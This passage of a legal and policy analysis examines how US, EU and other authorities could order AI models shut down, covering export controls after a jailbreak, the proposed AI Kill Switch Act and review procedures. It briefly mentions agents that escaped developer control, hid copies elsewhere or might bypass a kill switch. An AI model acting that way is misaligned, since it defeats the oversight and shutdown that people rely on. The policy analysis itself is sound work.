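The answer depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the control covers | Whom it cuts off | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who handle the file, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Well |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, for some outputs |
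| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, under the bureau's past guidance |

A control on the weights has the strongest legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. But the French engineer never receives them, so she could keep using Fable 5. The control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that these staff might include researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

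A control on dangerous outputs would address officials' concern more directly. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign user, that text might qualify as technology, and the user would certainly have received it. But the letter to Anthropic named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Most of what a model writes has nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would have to argue that only a complete ban could stop the dangerous outputs. That argument depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards work, which was in dispute.

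Anthropic understood the order as a control on any use, which is the hardest reading to defend. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites BIS opinions going back to 2009 that treat cloud services as outside the bureau's control. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that in 2016 BIS said "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code.

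Commerce could reply that enough answers do reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If sharing object code does not count as a release despite that possibility, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat count as one.

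The government's position has some merit. Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out its case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of civilian technology with military uses that the system exists to govern. This argument is persuasive about what Congress wanted to protect, but less persuasive that answering a question counts as exporting the model.

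Anthropic could have read the letter narrowly, kept foreign employees away from the weights, and continued to serve customers. IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered remote use. But a deliberate violation of the Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would risk those penalties on a Friday evening by relying on their lawyers' interpretation. Reddie suggests that shutting off access may also have served a political purpose for the company.

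The Act also makes a quick challenge difficult. It exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on when they ask courts to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate reason for the case.

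The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests why this limit on review matters. The government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Officials had to file the record behind their decision, and the judge could read it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), "The record is slim." Commerce might never have to produce a comparable record for an export letter.

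### What Congress and Commerce have done since

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about remote use by adding remote access to the list of things BIS can control. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) records that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, five months before the order. The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips over the internet, but the wording may cover more than that.

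The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that passed the US House of Representatives defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. That would include the French engineer in Boston if the server was in Virginia. IAPS thinks the text appears to cover software services, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American models. Officials would first have to determine that using the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

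The Senate's version is much narrower, covering only rented computing infrastructure and only customers connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would not have authorised the June order. IAPS recommends broadening it to include managed services for training and running models. The institute also sees a case for covering software services if Congress sets careful limits, because officials would then rely less on laws that don't fit.

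The Senate had not yet voted on the bill by 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of bills restricting chip sales to China to the defence bill. His support may help this bill, but it doesn't guarantee its inclusion.

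Commerce has made a rule on remote access to chips but not on access to models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

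BIS could do this without the new Act because a chip is a physical export, and the bureau can set conditions on how the buyer uses it. An American model running on American servers involves no such export for it to regulate. The rule might eventually cut a Chinese company's model off from the foreign servers it runs on, but data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which is far too slow for an emergency.

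The same rule abolished the only export classification written for model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the classification. It was still in the regulations in June 2026, but because it covered weights, it would not clearly have applied to people using a hosted model. Without the classification, an official who wanted to restrict another model would probably have to send another letter.

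### Other powers the government could use

Export law is only one way to stop a model under existing law. The alternatives differ in whom they bind and whether a judge must approve them first.

| Route | Whom it reaches | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | One company's dealings with foreign persons | Hours | Afterwards, on limited grounds |
| Emergency economic powers | Transactions in which a foreigner has an interest | A day, if the President has already declared a suitable emergency | Afterwards, in federal court |
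| Defense Production Act | Companies that supply goods, services or facilities | Days | Afterwards, in federal court |
| Injunction sought by the government | Named defendants, and people who knowingly act with them | A day in an emergency | A judge decides first |
| Injunction sought by private plaintiffs | The same | Usually weeks or months | A judge decides first |

The speeds are estimates of what officials or plaintiffs could achieve with their papers ready.

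**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury has used the Act to stop companies from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, so it has better precedents for cutting off a hosted service than Commerce does.

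Sanctions would suit a case in which officials knew which foreign group was misusing a model, because the President could forbid American developers to serve that group without cutting off other users. They would be a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, in which an American company's agents acted without foreign direction. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers using a standing emergency about foreign threats to American communications technology, but notes that the emergency was designed for imports. A new emergency declaration would avoid that mismatch but would need a real foreign threat to support it.

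The Act also bars the President from regulating "informational materials", under an exception known as the Berman Amendment. In August 2020 President Trump used the Act against the video app TikTok, and seven weeks later a federal judge blocked a ban on new downloads, finding that it probably violated the exception. Legion LegalTech makes a similar argument about Fable 5 in its complaint. No court has settled whether a model's answers are informational materials. If they are, the government might still be able to block payments for a model but not its answers.

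The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the President require companies to fill defence orders before other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The Act covers domestic companies even without a foreign buyer or user, so in that respect it is a better fit for a model that an American developer has lost control of.

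The Act is meant to ensure that the country has enough of what it needs, so using it to stop a service would reverse its purpose. It also restricts the President's control over civilian markets to scarce and critical materials. A government lawyer might still argue that the President could allocate a cloud provider's servers to defence work, taking them away from a dangerous model. A developer could ask a court to reject the order, though probably after complying. The Act protects companies that obey from liability for damages, so a provider would have some defence if its customers sued.

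Its most useful power in an emergency may be to demand information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power remains. Officials could use it to find out where a model runs and who controls the servers before choosing how to stop the model.

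**Injunctions.** A judge can order a company to stop what it is doing, but the government needs a legal claim, and a model's danger is not enough by itself. Federal law allows civil injunctions against fraud, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to halt unfair or deceptive business practices. Amazon's jailbreak report might have supported a claim that Anthropic had misled customers about its safeguards, but Anthropic had publicly warned that some jailbreaks would succeed.

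An agent that was stealing money would be a much easier case. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued the operators of Coreflood, a program that had infected about two million computers and helped thieves steal from bank accounts. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order that let the government take over the program's control servers and send infected computers a command to stop running it. Coreflood was far simpler than an AI agent and still responded to its control servers, but the case shows that a court can authorise a remote shutdown within days when officials know what to switch off and how.

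A federal restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, although a judge can extend it. The company then gets a hearing, which Anthropic did not get before or after the June letter. The drawback is that officials must show a judge their evidence, possibly under seal, before anyone has to act.

Private plaintiffs can also ask for injunctions. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices. They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

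The plaintiffs have to show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice it objects to. The plaintiffs also have to persuade a judge that developing a frontier model is unlawful or unfair, a claim with little precedent. If they seek an injunction before trial, the judge would normally require them to provide security to cover the companies' losses if the injunction proved to be a mistake. The security for halting development at five of the largest AI developers could be far beyond a nonprofit's means. An order against further development would not necessarily require the companies to switch off models that people already use.

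## Proposed shutdown laws: who gives the order and who reviews it

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would give the federal government a power written for stopping AI models, so that officials would not have to rely on a strained reading of export law again. Lieu argues the country needs the bill to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

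### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill covers a company only if it meets all of these tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing.
- It offers the system to outside customers through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

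The text of the bill requires both the revenue and computing thresholds to be met, although Yona describes them as alternatives in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. The bill exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The amount of computing needed to reach the $100 million threshold would depend on prices. If renting an advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million pays for 10,000 chips running for about five and a half months. If the price halves, the same training run costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers the resulting model. The Secretary could correct for this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

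The revenue test counts earnings from "such technology" in the previous year. If that phrase means one particular model, the bill would cover no model in the year of its release. Under that reading, an order could not have applied to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, until 2027. If the phrase means large AI systems in general, earnings from a company's older models count, so the bill could cover a new model in its first year. A court would probably prefer the broader reading because it fits the bill's purpose, but a company facing a shutdown would argue for the narrower one.

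A cloud provider that runs another company's model and sells access to it could also meet the tests. That would help when the developer can't stop the provider's copies. Operators of data centres, internet cables and power grids would mostly fall outside the bill, so the Secretary would still need other laws to reach them.

### What happens after an order

Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would impose these duties by rule within 90 days. The government would publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown within 180 days, so companies might have to build the mechanism about three months before the standards came out.

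The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

| Time | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable after the order | The company complies, preserves the weights and monitoring data, notifies users where it can and confirms that it has carried out the order |
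| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the order |
| No deadline | The court's ruling, the Secretary's report to Congress and the end of the order |

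The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, so the company could file on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case. Export-control decisions are exempt from ordinary administrative law, but the bill has no such exemption, so judges could also review whether the Secretary had acted reasonably on the evidence. In these respects a company would be better off than Anthropic was in June.

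A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations of the law carry a limit of $2 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks of AI revenue. But a company that makes $20 billion a year from one model takes in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat to a company that size because defying a judge is contempt.

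One clause could badly weaken these penalties. The bill does not count a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Congress presumably meant to spare companies a fine for a late form or a broken log. But the wording also seems to cover a shutdown mechanism that fails because of a software bug on the day the government orders its use. The company would have a month to repair the mechanism while the model kept running.

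### What the bill leaves out

The bill's largest omission is models that only a company's own staff use. It would not cover a developer with no outside customers for its AI, however powerful its models were. A developer that sells some models and keeps others to itself is a harder case, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype showed. Officials also can't order a company to stop a model that nobody outside the company knows about, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a joint letter to Senate leaders that AI companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models.

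The bill also exempts smaller companies. The mid-sized firm that lost control of its hacking agent in the Brown University example would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it.

Even a covered company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary, who would hold the emergency power, could therefore learn of an emergency two weeks after the company does. California's report recommends cutting the state's 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours, according to the Lost Coast Outpost.

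The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. If a company repairs the fault on the tenth day, it has missed the 48-hour window to seek reconsideration, and its remaining options are to go to court or ask for a meeting, which the Secretary may refuse. A hospital that depends on the model can't petition, because only the company has that right. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, and it exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. Congress would receive a report on the incident, but the public might never learn why the model went offline.

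### California's report and the other federal bills

Newsom revived the idea of a shutdown power in September 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that he told agencies to draft new safety rules two years after vetoing a tougher law. He also convened four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California, the state's Government Operations Agency consulted the experts and the Office of Emergency Services and published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November.

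Under the report's proposal, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, before a court reviews it. Because the power would apply only when a company refuses to contain its own system, officials would presumably have to ask the company to act first, a step the federal bill does not include. The report does not name the official who would give the order. The choice matters because a governor with national ambitions, an emergency manager and a technical regulator would judge the same evidence differently.

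The three most serious federal bills on frontier AI are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Power over a dangerous model | Who would hold it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
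|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Limit or shut down a model after an incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies must build a shutdown mechanism | Not clear from published accounts | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Issue emergency halting orders and block releases | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
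| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval for a release | New regulator in Commerce | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Block a dangerous model | New regulator in Commerce | Revised version in the House, not passed |
| California's report | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | The state, with no official named | Recommendation only |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three proposals to a kill switch. The Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost as soon as it became law, although most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use, which would fill much of the Kill Switch Act's largest gap. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals.

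Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Refusing approval does less damage than stopping a model in service, because hospitals and banks do not yet depend on an unreleased model. But approval is only as reliable as the tests used to grant it, and some dangers appear only after millions of people start using a model.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the original version as H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte co-led that version but has not formally joined the revised bill.

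None of the three would override stronger state laws. If Congress and California both acted, the same developer could receive conflicting federal and state orders. California might order a San Francisco company to switch off a model that the Pentagon wanted to keep using. Unless the company could separate California users from the rest, a state order would also affect users in the other 49 states, which would invite a constitutional challenge.

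### Why none of this is law yet

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy".

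Kennedy himself told Fox News that Senate Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything, although one objection doesn't show that a majority opposed the bill. The House was slow too. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee there, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Federal bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help Lieu, Trahan and Schiff, though a bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. California may move sooner. Its legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

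### The argument for a government power

The case for letting officials order a shutdown rests on four premises:

1. A developer may refuse to stop a dangerous model, or may delay.
2. Serious harm may happen before a court can act.
3. Officials can judge the evidence well enough to know when to intervene.
4. The company can carry out the order, and doing so will stop the harm.

Developers may delay a shutdown to wait for more evidence, because stopping a model can lose them money. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that technology companies have repeatedly shown that they cannot be left to set their own safety rules. If David Sacks's account is accurate, the June dispute is an example of a developer refusing to act.

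Some developers have acted without an order, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running internal model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Dario Amodei said in September that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. That is weak evidence that they would follow their own advice in an emergency, because a slowdown that binds everyone does little to a company's competitive position, while a shutdown hits one company alone. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

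Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also make the narrower argument that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their models. Requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism would address this without giving any official the power to use it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build the controls, and supporters have to justify a government order by pointing to the rarer company that has a switch and won't use it.

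**Courts may be too slow.** Even a same-day restraining order takes time to prepare. An agent that steals $1 million an hour would take $24 million in a day, and one attacking a hospital network could kill people. The objection is that a direct order takes time too. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that an incident had occurred, consult two other officials and work out which company to contact. If that took ten hours and a prepared judge took another six, bypassing the court would save only six hours. That could matter a lot in an attack on a power grid, but it would have made little difference to the jailbreak that led to the June order.

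The weakest premise is that officials will judge the evidence correctly. In the June case, Commerce acted against a model even though its own experts reportedly considered the model's original safeguards very strong. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier's question of who should order a shutdown therefore matters a great deal. Maldonado objects that Anthropic and Commerce settled the June dispute through private letters, which produced no published standard for the shutdown or the model's return.

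Besides time for repairs, Maldonado wants companies to have written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines and a way to appeal. She also proposes a common rating system for jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to regulators and developers. These protections would have suited the June case but would be dangerous if an agent were causing more damage every minute. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe, but someone still has to decide whether it applies, probably before the company has replied.

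Officials may have secret intelligence that the developer lacks, for example that a foreign group is using the developer's model to plan an attack. But the developer usually knows far more about how the model behaves. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would narrow that gap for the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main centre for testing frontier models. The Kill Switch Act, however, would give the shutdown decision to Homeland Security.

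**A shutdown order may not work.** It is fairly likely to stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but less likely when customers hold their own copies or an agent has hidden one elsewhere. DW also reports concerns that future models may be sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. The Kill Switch Act would require the government to verify compliance after each order, so it would at least learn whether the company had stopped the copies it controls.

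The case for a government shutdown power is strongest when a known company controls a fast-moving system, the damage is visible and the company won't act. It is weakest when the danger is predicted from disputed tests. A law that covers both situations needs a way to correct mistakes quickly.

### Review before or after the order

Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown prevents some mistaken shutdowns but delays justified ones. A rough calculation shows how much this tradeoff depends on the speed of review after a shutdown.

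Suppose a real incident causes $1 million of damage an hour, and getting a judge's approval takes 12 hours. The delay costs $12 million. Suppose also that a mistaken shutdown costs users $10 million a day until someone reverses it. Let *q* be the share of proposed orders that are mistaken, and assume that the judge always decides correctly. If a court takes 30 days to reverse a mistake, acting first is cheaper only when

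12 × (1 − *q*) > 300 × *q*,

which means that officials must be wrong less than about 4% of the time. If a court reverses mistakes within three days, 30 replaces 300 in the formula and officials can be wrong up to about 29% of the time.

| Damage from a real incident | Time to reverse a mistaken order | Acting first is cheaper if officials are wrong less than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million an hour | 30 days | 4% of the time |
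| $1 million an hour | 3 days | 29% of the time |
| $100 million an hour | 30 days | 80% of the time |

The figures are invented, and judges make mistakes too, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Fast review lets a government act on weaker evidence, and prior approval makes little sense when each hour of delay is extremely harmful. The Kill Switch Act permits immediate action but sets no deadline for the court, so a mistaken order could last for months if the judges refused to suspend it.

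A shutdown law could adopt a compromise from American wiretapping law, which lets officials begin listening in certain emergencies before a judge has approved it but requires them to apply for an order within 48 hours. The government could similarly stop a model at once but would have to bring its evidence to a judge within two days. Because the government would have to start the case, the company would get a hearing without filing anything. A generalist judge may struggle with the evidence, so Congress could assign these cases to a small group of judges with security clearances and technical advisers.

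### Orders that expire

An expiry date prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent through inaction. Congress used one in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, which lets inspectors order an immediate halt to a dangerous mining operation. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site or the operator waives the hearing.

A shorter limit would suit AI models because customers can lose a lot of work in 30 days. An initial order might last 72 hours, and a judge could renew it for two weeks at a time if the government showed that the danger remained. The main risk is that an order expires before a real problem is solved, particularly if the evidence is hard to gather or a court is closed. A law could reduce that risk by keeping the order in force for a short fixed period after the government applies for renewal. Officials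 might also seek renewals out of habit, so each application should include new evidence of what the company has and has not fixed.

### One official, two officials or a commission

The Kill Switch Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to consult certain officials, but the Secretary could ignore their advice. A two-person rule would require a second official, perhaps the Commerce Secretary, to agree to a shutdown order.

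Suppose each official would approve 10% of unjustified orders. If they judged independently, both would approve only 1%. But if each would also refuse 10% of justified orders, requiring both approvals would raise the share of justified orders blocked from 10% to 19%. In practice, both would probably read the same intelligence report and make the same mistakes, so they would both approve more than 1% of unjustified orders. Requiring both approvals would also do little to restrain a President who wanted a model shut down, since the President can dismiss both officials.

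A law could limit the delay by letting either official suspend a model for a day and requiring both to agree to anything longer. Each official would need a deputy authorized to act at any hour.

An independent commission would be further from politics. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure that would create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. Members of such a body could build expertise over several years and would not need the governor's approval for each decision. But a commission that has to assemble and vote is poorly suited to the first hour of an emergency and would be better at deciding whether to renew a shutdown order. Independence has also become harder to guarantee at the federal level, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from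 dismissal by the President.

### Due process and free speech

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which usually means a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld a federal mining law that allowed orders to halt mining immediately, partly because the law set fairly specific standards and gave operators a quick way to seek relief. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, the same period that the Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary.

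The mining precedent suggests that a law can let officials stop a model before the company has had a hearing, but it gives less support for the Kill Switch Act's standard for issuing an order. A mining inspector looks for an immediate danger to the public or serious environmental harm, while the Act would permit an order after a model had pursued any unintended goal outside testing. A company could argue that this standard is so broad that it gives the Secretary too much discretion, especially with no expiry date. Requiring written reasons and a prompt hearing would make the law easier to defend.

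A shutdown also raises free speech concerns, because it stops people from using the model to write, research and argue as well as stopping the dangerous use. The law here is less settled. Courts have not decided how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers, though users could also claim a right to receive them. The government's best reply is that it objects to the model's actions rather than its speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Stopping an agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems looks much like that case.

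Stopping a model because it explains how to make a weapon is harder to defend on those grounds, because the government would be objecting to the words themselves. The Kill Switch Act has a related weakness: after an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that posed a risk of violating the company's terms of service, which may forbid lawful speech. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't limit it to accounts that were involved.

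If courts treated a model's answers as protected speech, the review procedure would probably have to change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. The Kill Switch Act puts the burden of going to court on the company.

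## Shutdown powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The American proposals assume that American courts can enforce a shutdown order against the company that receives it. Other governments usually can't assume the same of their own courts, because many leading developers are American and a model used in Paris or London may run on servers in Virginia. These governments can mainly control whether the model is available inside their borders. The European Union has a written power to withdraw a model from its market. The British government has rejected a kill switch, and China relies on its general controls over online services.

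### Three powers in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The organisation using the system controls the button, and no official can press it. Pressing it leaves the underlying model running for everyone else. The bank's payment agent from the earlier examples might not need a button, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection.

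Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other member states must restrict the system too.

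JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that national authorities will do most of the enforcement, but that the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and delegates the work to its AI Office. Under Article 93, the Commission can have a developer restrict a model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not separately for models. Withdrawal only prevents further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already hold. For a hosted model, the two have much the same effect because the developer stops answering European requests. But if a bank runs a licensed copy on its own premises, withdrawal alone would leave that copy working.

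| Power | Who uses it | What it stops | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button (Article 14) | The person overseeing the system | One organisation's high-risk system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| National order (Article 79) | A national authority | An AI system in one country, and later perhaps across the EU | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission measures (Article 93) | The European Commission | A general-purpose model across the EU | 2 August 2026 |

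The stop-button rule was originally due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. The delay also weakens the national authorities for now, because an Article 79 order normally depends on finding a breach, and most of the rules that a high-risk system could breach don't apply yet. The authorities can still act against practices that the Act bans. An older EU regulation on product safety checks also requires them to remove products that present a serious risk when nothing else would work.

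### What the Commission has to do first

The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the developer has to provide access. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert.

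Officials may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that if the developer responds with commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer facing withdrawal therefore has a strong reason to offer them. American officials had no comparable way to bind Anthropic to the promises it made in June.

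The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting, but that requirement does not apply if the matter is too urgent to wait.

It is less clear how much evidence the Commission needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can demand mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The line on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text sets the lowest bar for the most drastic measure. A developer would argue against this reading because EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate. Lawfare takes the narrower view that the power arises when the AI Office finds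 non-compliance or a serious systemic risk.

The article calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Under the American AI Kill Switch Act, which limits penalties to $20 million a day, a company would have to disobey for about a month to owe a similar amount. The developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless the judges suspended it.

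As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used Article 93. Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, which makes an early case against an older model less likely.

### What happened when Italy stopped ChatGPT

European regulators have used data-protection law to interrupt AI services. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The block did not affect users in other countries, and people in Italy could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

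An order to withdraw a model from Europe would be much easier to obey than the order Anthropic received in June 2026. That order depended on nationality, while a European withdrawal would depend on location, which a developer can reasonably guess from a user's internet address. The developer would therefore probably not have to switch off its model worldwide.

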